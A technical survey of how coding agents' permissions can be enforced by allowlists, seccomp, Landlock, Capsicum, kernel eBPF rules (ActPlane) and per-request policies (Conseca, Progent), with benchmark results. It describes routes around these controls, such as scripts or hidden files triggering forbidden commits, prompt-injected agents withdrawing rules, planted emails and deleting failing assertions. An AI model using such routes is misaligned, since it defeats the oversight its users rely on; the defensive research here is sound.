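Compatibility is a much bigger obstacle for coding agents. seL4 has no Unix programming interface, so bash, git and pytest can't run on it directly. Microkit also allows at most 63 protection domains in a system, and at most 63 channels and hardware interrupts for each domain. That is enough for an accounts office, but not for giving every program that a software build might start its own domain. A developer could run Linux in a virtual machine on seL4 and keep sensitive tools, such as one that holds a deployment key, in their own domains. Then a malicious build script couldn't read the key, but it could still read and change whatever Linux lets it use inside the virtual machine.

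## One coding task written as permissions at different levels of detail

Suppose Ana asks a coding agent to fix the failing test in `tests/test_login.py`, install the package freezegun from PyPI, and commit the result on the branch `fix-login` without pushing it. PyPI is the public registry for Python packages, and freezegun lets tests set a fake date. The five policies below are untested sketches that follow each mechanism's documented rules.

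### As commands and system calls

In Claude Code's format, the request might become this command allowlist:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(.venv/bin/pytest *)",
      "Bash(.venv/bin/pip install freezegun)",
      "Bash(git switch -c fix-login)",
      "Bash(git add *)",
      "Bash(git commit *)"
    ],
    "deny": ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

The directory `.venv` holds the project's Python packages. Ana could write these rules herself, and they are close to the words of her request. But pytest runs whatever code the tests contain, so a test that calls `git push` from Python can push with Ana's credentials. The commit rule can't specify a branch, because `git commit` uses whichever branch is current, so the agent commits to the wrong one if it forgets to switch. If the agent writes `python -m pytest`, which does almost the same thing as the approved command,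 no rule matches and Ana gets a prompt.

A syscall filter can't refer to pytest, the project or PyPI. Installing the package requires internet access and the other steps mostly don't, so the harness could start two shells with different filters:

```
both shells:     refuse mount, ptrace, bpf, init_module,
                 finit_module and io_uring_setup
editing shell:   also refuse socket, unless the family is local
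otherwise:       allow
```

A real filter would also need the architecture checks. In the editing shell, `git push` can't connect to a server. But both shells can read or delete any file that Ana can, and if a package runs code during installation, that code could upload her SSH key.

The editing shell's filter also breaks some legitimate tests. A login test may start a small web server on the same machine and connect to it at 127.0.0.1, which requires an internet socket that the filter blocks.

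### As directories and servers

With Landlock and an egress proxy, one shell can do the whole task:

```
read and run:   /usr  /etc  /dev  /home/ana/project  /tmp/agent
write:          /home/ana/project  /tmp/agent  /dev/null
network:        only through the egress proxy
proxy:          pypi.org  files.pythonhosted.org
```

PyPI lists its packages on `pypi.org` and serves the files from `files.pythonhosted.org`. The harness also needs a separate network namespace to force traffic through the proxy.

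The shell can no longer read Ana's SSH key. It can't push to a Git server either, however the agent words the command, because the proxy blocks that destination. But if Ana's name and email address are in `~/.gitconfig`, Git can't read them, and the commit fails until someone adds that file to the rules.

Protecting Git's hooks is harder. During a commit, Git normally creates a temporary file directly inside `.git` and renames it to replace the index, its list of files for the next commit. The shell therefore needs permission to create files in `.git`. A Landlock rule for that directory also covers the hooks, so the harness would have to put a read-only mount over them or let a program outside the sandbox make the commit.

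The proxy allows every package on PyPI, including a malicious one with a name similar to freezegun. A proxy that can read the requests could allow only freezegun's page. But freezegun, the one package Ana asked for, depends on python-dateutil, which depends on a package called six, so the installation would fail on a fresh machine.

### As descriptors and functions

With Capsicum, the harness could run each step in its own process and give it only the descriptors for that step:

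```
edit:      src/ and tests/ (read and write)
test:      the project and Python's libraries (read),
           a scratch directory (write)
install:   connected sockets to PyPI's two servers,
           Python's libraries (read), .venv/ (read and write)
commit:    the project (read), .git/ (read and write)
```

This version limits the tests much more tightly, since a hostile test can neither contact a server nor change the source code. But pytest, pip and Git open files by path, so a programmer would have to adapt them or write helper programs. Like the Landlock rule, the descriptor for `.git` covers the hooks.

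The last version replaces the shell with separate tools, as in Alhindi's accounts team. On Linux, each tool could run as its own process, and the agent could get one local socket per function:

```
read(path)           any project file outside .git
write(path, text)    only in src/ and tests/
run_tests()          in a sandbox without internet access
install()            freezegun and its dependencies, at fixed versions
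commit(message)      on fix-login, without running hooks
```

The agent can't push, because no tool offers that function. It can't choose another branch or package, because the tools' developer hard-coded both. It also can't run one test on its own, look at the project's history or install a second package. The developer would have to add a function for each of these, and all of this code becomes part of the trusted computing base. `run_tests` still executes code the agent wrote, so it needs its own kernel-enforced sandbox.

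| Version | What it permits beyond the task | What it breaks | Who could write it | When it must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command allowlist | Anything a test does, including a push | Other wordings of the same command, which cause prompts | Ana | The project changes its tools |
| seccomp filter | Reading or deleting any of Ana's files | Tests that use a local web server | Someone who knows Linux system calls | The kernel adds a dangerous call |
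| Landlock and egress proxy | Other packages, branches and Git hooks | The commit, if Git can't read Ana's name | A sandbox developer, with directories and domains from Ana | A task needs another directory or server |
| Capsicum descriptors | Other packages, branches and Git hooks | Unmodified pytest, pip and Git | A programmer who can adapt those tools | A tool needs another file or connection |
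| One channel per function | Unrelated edits in `src/` and `tests/` | Anything the developer didn't foresee | A tool developer | A task needs a new function or package |

All five versions let the agent make the test pass by deleting the failing assertion.

### Five kinds of detail

Ana's request specifies operations, such as installing and committing, and objects, such as the project and the registry. It also includes the package name and the branch name as argument values. Some permissions should be temporary, since only the installation needs PyPI. The origin of data matters too, because the package name should come from Ana and not from a stranger's README.

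| Version | Operation | Object | Argument value | Duration | Origin of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command allowlist | Named commands | Only as text in a command | Only as text in a command | Until someone changes the rules | No |
| seccomp filter | System calls | Only by descriptor number | Numbers, but not paths or addresses | Until the process ends | No |
| Landlock and egress proxy | Broad rights, such as writing | Files, directories and domains | Only in requests the proxy can read | Until the process ends | No |
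| Capsicum descriptors | Rights on each descriptor | Particular files, directories and connections | No | While a process holds the descriptor | No |
| One channel per function | Named functions | Whatever the tool's code allows | Whatever the tool's code checks | While the agent has the channel | Not from the channel alone |

Developers do use seccomp's limited argument checks. Alhindi and Hallett found them in 82% of the Debian packages that use seccomp and 79% of those in Fedora. But the checks cover only numbers, so they can't restrict the package name in Ana's task.

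The duration of a permission is hard to set because the agent decides on its next step as it works. A harness can withdraw a shell's network access when the tests start, as Wang and Zheng do with Sandlock, but it can't restore that access if it uses seccomp or Landlock. If the tests reveal that another package is missing, the harness has to start a new process with network access.

None of the five mechanisms records why the agent chose a value. Suppose a README contains an instruction to install a malicious package instead of freezegun. The kernel handles the connection to PyPI the same way for either package, and a tool that accepts a package name isn't given the source of that name. The `install()` function avoids this problem only because the agent doesn't supply a name.

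### Deriving filters from a program's code

Even experienced developers struggle to write narrow syscall filters by hand, so researchers have built tools that analyse a program to find which system calls it could make, then block the rest.

*sysfilter*, by DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues, analyses a compiled program together with its libraries. It maps which functions can call which others, collects every system call the program could make, and turns the list into a seccomp filter. DeMarinis and colleagues analysed about 30,000 programs from Debian. The median program needed 90 of the kernel's 347 system calls, and none needed more than 215. Even `/bin/false`, which only reports failure, needed 40, mostly to load its libraries.

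A filter protects against a kernel flaw only if the program doesn't need the system call that triggers it. DeMarinis and colleagues checked what share of the filtered programs could still make the calls involved in 23 known flaws. The share ranged from 0.09% for a flaw in a call that adjusts the clock to 64% for one in the common call `write`.

A server can have a stricter filter once it has started. It typically reads its configuration and opens its ports, then handles requests in a loop, which needs fewer system calls. *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction* (Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues) introduced separate filters for these two phases. *SysPart* (Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues, 2023) automatically found the main loop in six servers and applied a filter just before it. The loops needed 85 to 104 calls, compared with 98 to 119 in sysfilter's filters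 for the whole program.

This modest reduction blocked many more attacks. Rajagopalan and colleagues tested the filters against 535 shellcodes, short programs that attackers run after taking over a process. Depending on the server, the main-loop filters stopped 30% to 77% of them, even if the attacker replaced blocked calls with equivalent ones. The whole-program filters stopped 13% to 37%.

Because seccomp filters can only become stricter, the filter for the start-up phase must also allow everything the server will need later. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (2023) describes more flexible filters that reduced the attack surface of the start-up phase by 34% to 55%. *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF, an extended version of BPF, to switch filters when a server reaches a chosen function. Compared with a single filter, its strictest setting allowed nine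 servers an average of 35% fewer system calls during start-up and 22% fewer while serving requests. In the serving phase, its filters protected more of the servers against 17 of 45 kernel flaws and made no difference for the other 28.

The number of allowed calls is only a rough measure of how much kernel code an attacker can reach, because calls differ greatly in how much code they run. *SHARD* (Abubakar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) restricts the kernel code itself, separately for each system call in each application, rather than filtering system calls. On average, only 0.49% of the kernel's instructions remained accessible without extra checks for the database Redis, and 0.60% for the web server Nginx. Test workloads reveal only part of the code an application may legitimately need, so SHARD blocks code that its analysis rules out and runs uncertain cases with extra checks. It made Nginx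 10% to 36% slower.

Containers are closer to an agent's environment because they often hold several programs. *Confine* (2020) generated filters for 150 public Docker images and blocked at least 145 of 326 system calls in more than half of them. In a later study of 27 images, *Confine* blocked another 25% on average by giving the main application its own filter.

### What generated filters break

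DeMarinis and colleagues ran about 38,500 tests on 411 filtered programs, and every test passed. But they left out tests that required a program to run arbitrary external programs, which is a large part of an agent's work. According to *B-Side* (2024), no existing tool for compiled programs is guaranteed to find every system call a program needs.

Rajagopalan and colleagues found that such gaps have practical consequences. An earlier tool's filter for Bind, a server that looks up internet names, omitted a call that Bind makes while shutting down, so Bind ended abruptly. The web server Apache needs 14 more calls when it loads its encryption module, and an analysis of the main program alone would miss them.

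A correct filter can also stop working after an update. *Seccomp implications for glibc wrapper function changes* (2017) describes a filter that failed because a new version of the standard C library had switched its `open` function from the `open` system call to `openat`. The program's own code hadn't changed. Such failures are more likely when a filter returns "permission denied" for every unknown call. If it instead returns an error saying that the call doesn't exist, the library can often fall back to an older call.

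### Why these profiles suit servers better than shells

A server repeats similar work for months, while an agent's shell starts different programs for each task, and all of them inherit its filter.

*SysXCHG* (Gaidis, Atlidakis and Kemerlis, 2023) measured how much this inheritance adds. Bash alone needs 84 system calls. Its filter had to allow 176 for a script that compiled software packages and started 69 other programs, and 173 for an audio-processing script that started only three.

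Gaidis and colleagues modified Linux so that a program's filter replaces the previous one when the program starts. Each program file contains its own list of allowed calls, protected by a digital signature. Bash can then keep its 84 calls while a compiler gets a different set. In the package test, their fastest version added 1.71% to the running time.

This would help with Ana's installation, but it wouldn't produce a separate filter for every script the agent writes. All Python scripts run inside the same interpreter, so a filter attached to the interpreter has to suit all of them. A program the agent has just compiled has no signed list yet. Someone would have to decide whether to generate and sign one automatically, but doing so could allow hostile code to make any call it contains.

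DeMarinis and colleagues say that sysfilter isn't designed for command-line interpreters or other software that runs arbitrary programs. Rajagopalan and colleagues found that even the web servers Apache and Lighttpd can start a shell, but their analysis couldn't determine what the shell would run. *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (2020) adds an optional stage that observes such programs while they run, but any trace can miss what an agent's next task needs.

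Server filters can also block the call that starts other programs, but a shell can't work without that call. *C2C* (Ghavamnia, Palit and Polychronakis, 2022) uses a server's configuration to find disabled features and removes calls that only those features need, including the one that starts other programs.

Even a perfect filter for the installation would do little to protect Ana's private files. A malicious package can steal an SSH key by opening and reading the key file and sending its contents through a socket, and pip needs the same system calls to install a package. The filter mainly protects the kernel, and therefore the file and network rules it enforces.

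### How narrow the limits should be

A narrow limit is most useful when the permitted set rarely changes. Ana's coding tasks almost never require her SSH key, so the harness can block access to it without causing many failures. The same is true of mounting file systems and changing Git hooks. But the packages she needs change from task to task, and the system calls her software needs can change with any update.

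When a rule is too narrow, the agent may ask Ana for an exception. If the proxy allows only freezegun, she may be asked to approve the package six and have to judge whether it belongs in the project, even though she doesn't know it. Repeated prompts would add to her approval fatigue. A lockfile, which lists exact package versions and the hashes of their files, would be a better limit. The project's package manager can update it, and reviewers can check the changes before an agent uses the list.

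For this task, combining mechanisms would work better than using any of the five alone. Ana's harness could hide her home directory except for the project and `.gitconfig`, allow access to PyPI only during installation, and block the few system calls that ordinary development doesn't need. A separate tool could commit to `fix-login` but not push. Within the project, the agent could use an ordinary shell and edit any file outside `.git`. It could still damage the code, but Ana could review its changes and use Git to restore anything she had already committed.

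## Which project rules a kernel can check

Ana's request covered one task, but many projects also have standing rules for every task. Developers write them in instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, which the harness passes to the model as text. The model usually follows these rules, but nothing forces it to. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) presents a system that turns some of these rules into kernel checks. The paper also examines the instruction files of 64 popular GitHub repositories to find out how many rules suit this approach.

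### 1,361 rules from 64 repositories

The files contained 2,116 separate statements. About a third only described the project, such as its programming language. The other 1,361 were rules, meaning that they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent might do. Zheng and colleagues sorted the rules by what a program would need in order to check them:

| What the check needs | Share of rules | Example |
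|---|---|---|
| A judgement about reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of files | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One system event, such as a write to a file | 29% | "Never modify upstream source code." |
| The order of events or the flow of data | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

ActPlane covers only the last two groups, which contain 607 rules (45%). Zheng and colleagues count 83% of the rules as "system-observable". That share includes rules about file contents, which also concern something on the machine. But a program has to understand JavaScript to enforce a preference for `const`, so they leave such rules to linters, which check source code for mistakes and style.

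Rules about order or data flow are the smallest group, but 81% of the repositories had at least one. Some set a sequence, such as testing before committing. Others connect changes across files, such as updating the documentation whenever the program's behaviour changes. A rule may also forbid sending data from a password file over the network. A seccomp filter or a Landlock ruleset can't express these rules because neither records earlier events.

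Most rules also leave out information a program would need to apply them. "Run the full test suite" doesn't specify which command runs the tests. Of the 1,127 system-observable rules, only 26.4% included every necessary command and path. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, and 9.4%, such as a rule against updating dependencies without approval, depended on the current task. Among rules about order or data flow, 95% required knowledge of the project or the task. The makers of a coding agent therefore can't enforce most project rules with a fixed list.

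The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Zheng and colleagues favoured recent projects about AI agents and used language models to sort the statements, with people checking a sample of 100. Some rules are also harder to check than their group suggests. "Never push to main directly" counts as a rule about a single event, but an agent already on the main branch can run `git push` without naming the branch, so the check also needs Git's current state.

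### Labels that spread through processes and files

ActPlane compiles rules into a table for a checking engine inside the Linux kernel. The engine uses eBPF (extended BPF), which lets an administrator attach small programs to kernel events such as opening a file. The kernel first analyses each program and rejects it if it can't establish, for example, that the program's memory accesses are valid (*Agent-Warden*, 2026). Unlike a seccomp filter, an eBPF program can store data between events.

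ActPlane uses this storage for information-flow control, which means labelling data by its origin and carrying the labels along, so that rules can refer to where data came from. Suppose a project keeps its passwords in a file called `.env`, and a rule forbids anything labelled `SECRET` from reaching the network:

1. A script reads `.env`, and the kernel gives the script's process the label `SECRET`.
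2. The script writes a report, so the report gets the label too.
3. Another program reads the report and also gets the label.
4. When that program tries to connect to a server, the kernel refuses.

A child process inherits its parent's labels, so the script can't avoid the rule by starting another program to make the connection.

These labels are coarse because ActPlane tracks whole files and processes, not the data inside them. The kernel would refuse the connection even if the report contained only the number of lines in `.env`. Labels also never expire by default, so after a long session they may cover so many files and processes that ordinary work fails. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a new process without the old labels.

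Labels are hard to carry through the model. If the agent runs `cat .env`, the harness sends the output to the model, which could repeat a password in a later command. If reading that output gives the harness the `SECRET` label, the rule also cuts off the harness's connection to the model; otherwise, the label is lost. *Flowsh* has the shell label each command's output and return the label to the harness, so that it counts towards later decisions. When a command would break a rule, Flowsh lets the user approve or deny the data flow.

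An ActPlane rule has one of three effects. `notify` allows the operation and sends the agent a message. `block` prevents the operation. `kill` ends the process afterwards, by which time it may already have deleted a file. According to ActPlane's README, blocking requires a kernel feature called BPF-LSM, and without it rules can only notify or kill. ActPlane's developer documentation includes a function that checks whether the feature is active. Loading the engine also requires root or equivalent privileges, whereas any user can apply Landlock.

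### From "run tests before committing" to a refusal

For a project written in Go, the rule about testing could look like this (adapted from an example by Zheng and colleagues):

```
source CLAUDE = exec "claude"

rule tests-before-commit:
  block exec "git" "commit"
    if CLAUDE
    unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0 since write "**/*.go"
  because "Go files have changed. Run go test ./... and fix any failures."
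```

The first line labels Claude Code's process, and every program it starts inherits the label. The rule then blocks `git commit` unless `go test` has finished successfully since the last change to a Go file. A typical session might go as follows:

1. The agent reads the repository and learns that `go test` runs the tests. It writes the rule, which ActPlane compiles and loads into the kernel.
2. The agent edits `server.go`, and the kernel records that a Go file has changed.
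3. The agent runs the tests. One fails, so `go test` ends with an error status and the block on commits stays in place.
4. The agent runs `./release.sh`, a script it wrote earlier, which calls `git commit`. A command allowlist would check only the script's name. The kernel checks the attempt to start Git, finds the inherited label and refuses.
5. The kernel reports which rule matched. A program outside the kernel looks up the reason, and a hook in Claude Code passes it to the model.
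6. The agent fixes the bug and runs the tests again. They pass, and the next commit succeeds. If the agent edits another Go file, the kernel blocks commits again.

The original example uses `kill` instead of `block`, so Git would start before the kernel ended it.

The rule only approximates the sentence it came from. The agent can satisfy it by testing a single package, or by deleting the failing assertion and running the tests again. Changing a data file doesn't renew the block, even if the change breaks a test. The rule also doesn't cover `git merge`, which can create a commit.

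An agent could even commit without running `git`, by writing a short program that uses a Git library. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rule that names `git` doesn't cover a custom Git client, although ActPlane can still check the client's file writes and network connections. A rule could instead block every program from changing the files where Git records its branches until the tests pass. But creating a branch also changes those files, so Ana's agent couldn't create `fix-login` before then.

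Checks on tool calls can enforce some rules about order without the kernel. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) check each tool call against a history of earlier events. One of their rules for a shop's customer service agent requires the customer to confirm an exchange before the agent makes it. They also prove that the checking code follows its formal specification. This approach suits agents whose every important action is a separate tool call. In one test, LEANGUARD blocked general shell commands because it couldn't model their effects, and a coding agent could do little work under that limit.

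### Adding limits without removing them

An agent that writes its own rules might try to loosen someone else's. ActPlane prevents this with nested policy domains, each covering a process and its children. A child domain inherits all of its parent's rules and can add more, but it can't remove or weaken the inherited ones. For example, a company could forbid deleting production data, the main agent could add the rule about testing, and a subagent that writes documentation could be limited to the `docs` directory. All three rules would apply to the subagent.

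A checker inside the kernel enforces this when an agent submits a new rule. It also rejects indirect attempts to weaken a rule. For example, if an inherited rule exempts processes with a certain label, the agent can't create a label that triggers the exemption.

Whoever adds a rule can also disable it within their own domain, so an agent influenced by a prompt injection could withdraw the rule about testing if it wrote that rule itself. Zheng and colleagues accept this and describe the agent's own rules only as help for a cooperative agent that makes mistakes. Protection against a compromised agent comes from rules that someone loaded before the agent started. *ContractWarden* (2026), which calls ActPlane the closest system to its own, instead has the kernel protect a small set of assets that a person has authorised.

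Zheng and colleagues leave ActPlane's compiler out of the trusted computing base because, they argue, a bug in it could weaken only the agent's own rules. This seems to understate the risk, because the same compiler also translates the rules that users or companies load in advance. If it mistranslates one of those, the kernel will enforce the wrong rule.

### Rules written by a model

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model could translate the rules by giving all 607 enforceable ones, along with the relevant repositories, to a Codex agent running GPT-5.5. Every translation compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. The average cost was less than three cents per rule.

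A rule that compiles may still be wrong. ActPlane's language can match only one word of a command's arguments, so a single pattern can look for `push` or `main` but can't require both. Two language model agents cross-checked all the translations, and people reviewed 100. The figure of 607 also overstates enforcement, because 66% of the clauses in the translated rules only notify the agent, while 29% block an operation and 5% kill a process.

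### How ActPlane handled 190 traces

Zheng and colleagues then tested 38 rules from 15 repositories. For each rule, a model produced five traces, which are records of realistic coding sessions. Two traces complied with the rule and came close to breaking it. The other three broke it in different ways:

- **Direct:** the agent performs the forbidden action through an ordinary tool call.
- **Script:** the agent writes a script and runs it later, and the script performs the action.
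- **Hidden:** a supporting file contains the action, behind a command that looks harmless.

The researchers replayed each trace and let an agent running Qwen3.6-27B continue for up to five more steps. A language model then judged whether the agent moved towards compliance after a violation, or whether permitted work went ahead without interference.

| System | Violations handled correctly (of 114) | Compliant traces handled correctly (of 76) | Overall |
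|---|---|---|---|
| Command patterns | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| Language model reviewing each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

FIDES applies information-flow control to tool calls. A system that never intervened would score 40%, because 76 of the 190 traces complied with the rules. The three systems that check tool calls therefore did only slightly better than no system at all.

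The three alternatives performed about as well as ActPlane on direct violations. ActPlane's advantage came mainly from the script and hidden traces, and the alternatives scored close to zero on the hidden ones. ActPlane detected 77% of all violations, while the alternatives detected 34% to 40%. This supports the case for checking in the kernel, but the size of the advantage depends on the mix of traces. Two-thirds of these violations were indirect by design, so ActPlane would help less if real agents mostly break rules directly.

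Real agents may also break rules less often than the test suggests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with a gate enforcing a written rule, and the agents tried to break the rule in 5 of 90 steps. One agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, made all five attempts.

ActPlane interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant traces, and overly broad rules caused 17 of these false alarms. Overly narrow rules also let violations through. The researchers showed the rule-writing model the 28 violations that ActPlane had handled incorrectly and let it revise the rules once. With the revised rules, ActPlane handled 26 of them correctly. But the researchers reran only those 28 traces, so the result doesn't show whether the new rules would interfere with more permitted work.

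The judge was the same model as the agent it assessed. Sankar and colleagues used a similar judge in some of their tests, and they treat its verdicts as approximate for this reason and because it can miss evidence. Zheng and colleagues checked the verdicts the judge flagged as uncertain and 50 random ones, and agreed with all of them. When they repeated the test with a DeepSeek model as both agent and judge, ActPlane scored 77.4% and again came first. The ranking therefore looks reliable, although checking each machine's files and processes would have given stronger evidence that the forbidden actions didn't happen.

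### What an explained refusal changes

ActPlane handled 86 violations correctly with explanations but only 27 without them. It used the same kernel engine in both cases and detected almost as many violations without explanations (about 86, compared with 88). The results differed because the agent moved towards compliance after nearly every detected violation when explanations were included, but after less than a third when they weren't.

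The other 59 or so detected violations count as misses because the judge's instructions give credit only if the agent becomes aware of the violation. The kernel may still have stopped some of those actions. Removing explanations also makes a `notify` rule useless, since all it does is send a message. That could explain why false alarms fell from 18 to 1. The comparison shows that explanations help agents follow rules, but not that unexplained refusals fail to prevent harm.

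Studies of systems that check tool calls also found that agents complete more tasks when a refusal includes reasons. In *MetaPermit* (2026), an agent completed the user's task in 50% of cases after a refusal with structured reasons, compared with 32.5% after a generic refusal. Sankar and colleagues found a smaller effect. When LEANGUARD returned a hint and the rule that a call had broken, average task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, with improvements for four of the five models tested.

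*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reason given for a failure affects what a model does next, by giving nine models the same failures with different stated causes. When the message gave no cause, the models tried another route about as often as after a technical fault. When it said that a policy forbade the action, every model did so less often than after a fault, by 9 to 50 percentage points. However, extra advice about how to continue can undo much of this effect, so refusals need careful wording.

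When the kernel refuses a network connection without giving a reason, many repeated attempts can follow. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under strict limits and recorded an average of 10.5 such refusals in trials with blocked network access, compared with 1.4 for refused privileges. Some of the network attempts may have been automatic retries by package managers, which explaining the refusal to the model wouldn't prevent.

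*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested 13 open models and found that the same error text could lead to different behaviour depending on where it appeared in the conversation and how much of the failed exchange remained. ActPlane sends its explanations through the harness's hooks, so its results may not carry over to a harness that delivers them differently.

### Speed and complete tasks

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane made replaying an agent's session take 1.9% longer and compiling the Linux kernel take 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%, and opening a file took about 13 microseconds instead of 0.6. No rule matched during these measurements, so they don't include the time an agent takes to respond to a refusal.

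Zheng and colleagues also tested ActPlane on complete coding tasks from the benchmark OctoBench. They chose 21 tasks with rules that ActPlane could enforce and excluded 196 that had no such rules. Compared with no enforcement, scores for doing what the user asked rose by 9.9 points, but scores for following rules, ActPlane's main purpose, rose by only 2.8. A separate GPT-5.5 agent wrote the rules and revised them 110 times during the tasks, so some of the improvement may have come from its guidance rather than from kernel enforcement.

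The largest test used OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks. Completing any of these tasks as requested has an unsafe effect, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. Before each task, a GPT-5.5 agent read the description and wrote rules that the working agent couldn't change. For 58 tasks, it found nothing for the kernel to check. Without ActPlane, the working agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of these (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that were safe without it, because a rule matched a harmless operation.

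In some of the 28 unsafe tasks that ActPlane didn't stop, the harm was in a chat message or the text of a file, which ActPlane doesn't check. In others, the agent uploaded a file or changed a database inside a separate service. The rules covered the intended harm, but ActPlane had no hook on the route the agent took.

The 74% figure is little evidence about prompt injection, because in these tasks the harm was part of the user's request. A model that could write a rule against that harm could often have refused the task or warned the user instead. With prompt injection, the harmful instruction arrives after the task has begun, and the original request may contain no sign of what to block. Whoever writes the rules then has to work out what the task needs and block everything else.

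## Turning a user's request into permissions

None of the five policies for Ana's task followed automatically from her request. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines least privilege for an agent as the smallest set of actions, including each action's arguments, that fulfils the user's request. The paper adds that this set is "often not known in advance". The user, a developer or a model has to work it out.

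### Choosing an object as the grant

An older answer, from capability research, is to treat the user's ordinary choice of an object as permission to use it. The powerbox on macOS does this when a user picks a file, and web browsers have a similar safeguard. According to Microsoft's *Allow file or directory picker APIs to be called*, a web page can open a file picker only if the user has just made a gesture, such as a click. Administrators can exempt sites of their choice from this requirement.

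When a user points to a specific object, the harness can give the agent access to that object alone. For example, Ana might attach a contract to her message, or select an email and ask for a reply. No model has to interpret her request to decide what access to grant, and text inside the contract can't change which file she attached. But Ana has to make the selection herself, and an agent that controls her mouse could also click in the file picker, so the harness would have to block the agent from using the picker.

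Permissions must specify what the agent may do with an object as well as which object it may use. An agent that can answer an email may also be able to forward or delete it. Many requests don't identify a specific object, as several examples in *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) show. "Handle my inbox" covers every message. "Reply to Bob" is ambiguous if two Bobs have written. If asked to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent can identify that person only by reading the transaction history.

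The harness could show the user last week's payments and ask which one to refund. Asking the user to choose is harder with code because Ana's request names the failing test, but she may not know which source file contains the bug.

### A person decides for each file

*ContractWarden* has a person choose the objects in advance and the kernel enforce the choice. The person first lists the files and directories that matter. For each task, a model suggests one of three settings for every item on the list, and the person makes the final decision:

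- `allow` adds no restriction.
- `deny` stops the task from opening, changing, renaming or deleting the item.
- `no_egress` lets the task read the item, but any process that does so loses network access.

Ana might choose `deny` for her SSH key and `no_egress` for a customer database that her tests use.

ContractWarden starts the task's program but holds it until the kernel has loaded the settings. If any step fails, the program never runs. The kernel then spreads the `no_egress` restriction through child processes, files, pipes and local sockets, much as ActPlane spreads its labels. It also checks data sent over existing connections, because a hostile program could otherwise connect to a server, then read the database and send its contents through the open connection.

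ContractWarden's designers ran 19 security tests 30 times each, and all 570 runs gave the expected result. Benchmarks that mostly read files took 12% to 13% longer in a virtual machine and 36% to 62% longer on a physical one. Its designers haven't yet tested realistic agent workloads or studied whether people choose the right settings. The second gap seems more serious, because the kernel can only enforce the settings people choose, and files nobody listed are unprotected. ContractWarden also can't make an exception for one approved server, so a program that has read the customer database can't upload a legitimate report anywhere.

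### Rules that a model writes for each request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes having a language model write a new policy for each request. In the paper's system, Conseca, this model receives the request, descriptions of the tools, and any other information the developer trusts. In the prototype, that information includes email addresses and the names of files and directories. The model doesn't receive the contents of emails or files, so instructions hidden there can't influence the policy. Ordinary code checks each command against the policy before the harness runs it.

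For a request to answer urgent work emails, the model allowed `send_email` only if the sender was Alice, the recipient's address contained `@work.com` and the subject contained "urgent". It blocked `delete_email` entirely. It also wrote a reason for each rule, which the agent receives when an action is refused.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked this unless the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The result shows why a policy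 should take the user's request into account, but a test with one planted message can't measure how often the defence works.

The information Conseca trusts isn't always safe. Someone who sends Alice an attachment may choose its file name, and an instruction in that name could reach the model that writes the policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge a similar risk with email addresses. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that a compromised agent can also look for harmful actions that the policy allows. Under the example policy, it could put "urgent" in the subject of any message to a colleague.

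Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change as the agent learns more. In their main example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

1. From the request, a model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding the tools for this. The new policy would allow more than the old one, so it needs approval.
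3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes allowing Slack messages only to that name. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this fools the model into proposing `send_email`, the change again needs approval.

Progent compares policies with a solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be true. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, an update from *P* to *P′* takes effect automatically only if:

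```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one blocked. Persuasive text can change what the model proposes, but not how the solver classifies the proposal.

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on both. However, these tests simulated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the policy, so the results measure how well GPT-4o wrote the rules, not how much protection the approval step adds. On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when policy updates were turned off, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

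Sapien, a system by Tiffany and colleagues, adds memory of earlier calls. For the refund, it can require the agent to list the transactions first and then send money only to someone on last week's list, for the amount that person sent. A fixed rule about `send_money` alone can't express this, because nobody knows the recipient when the task begins.

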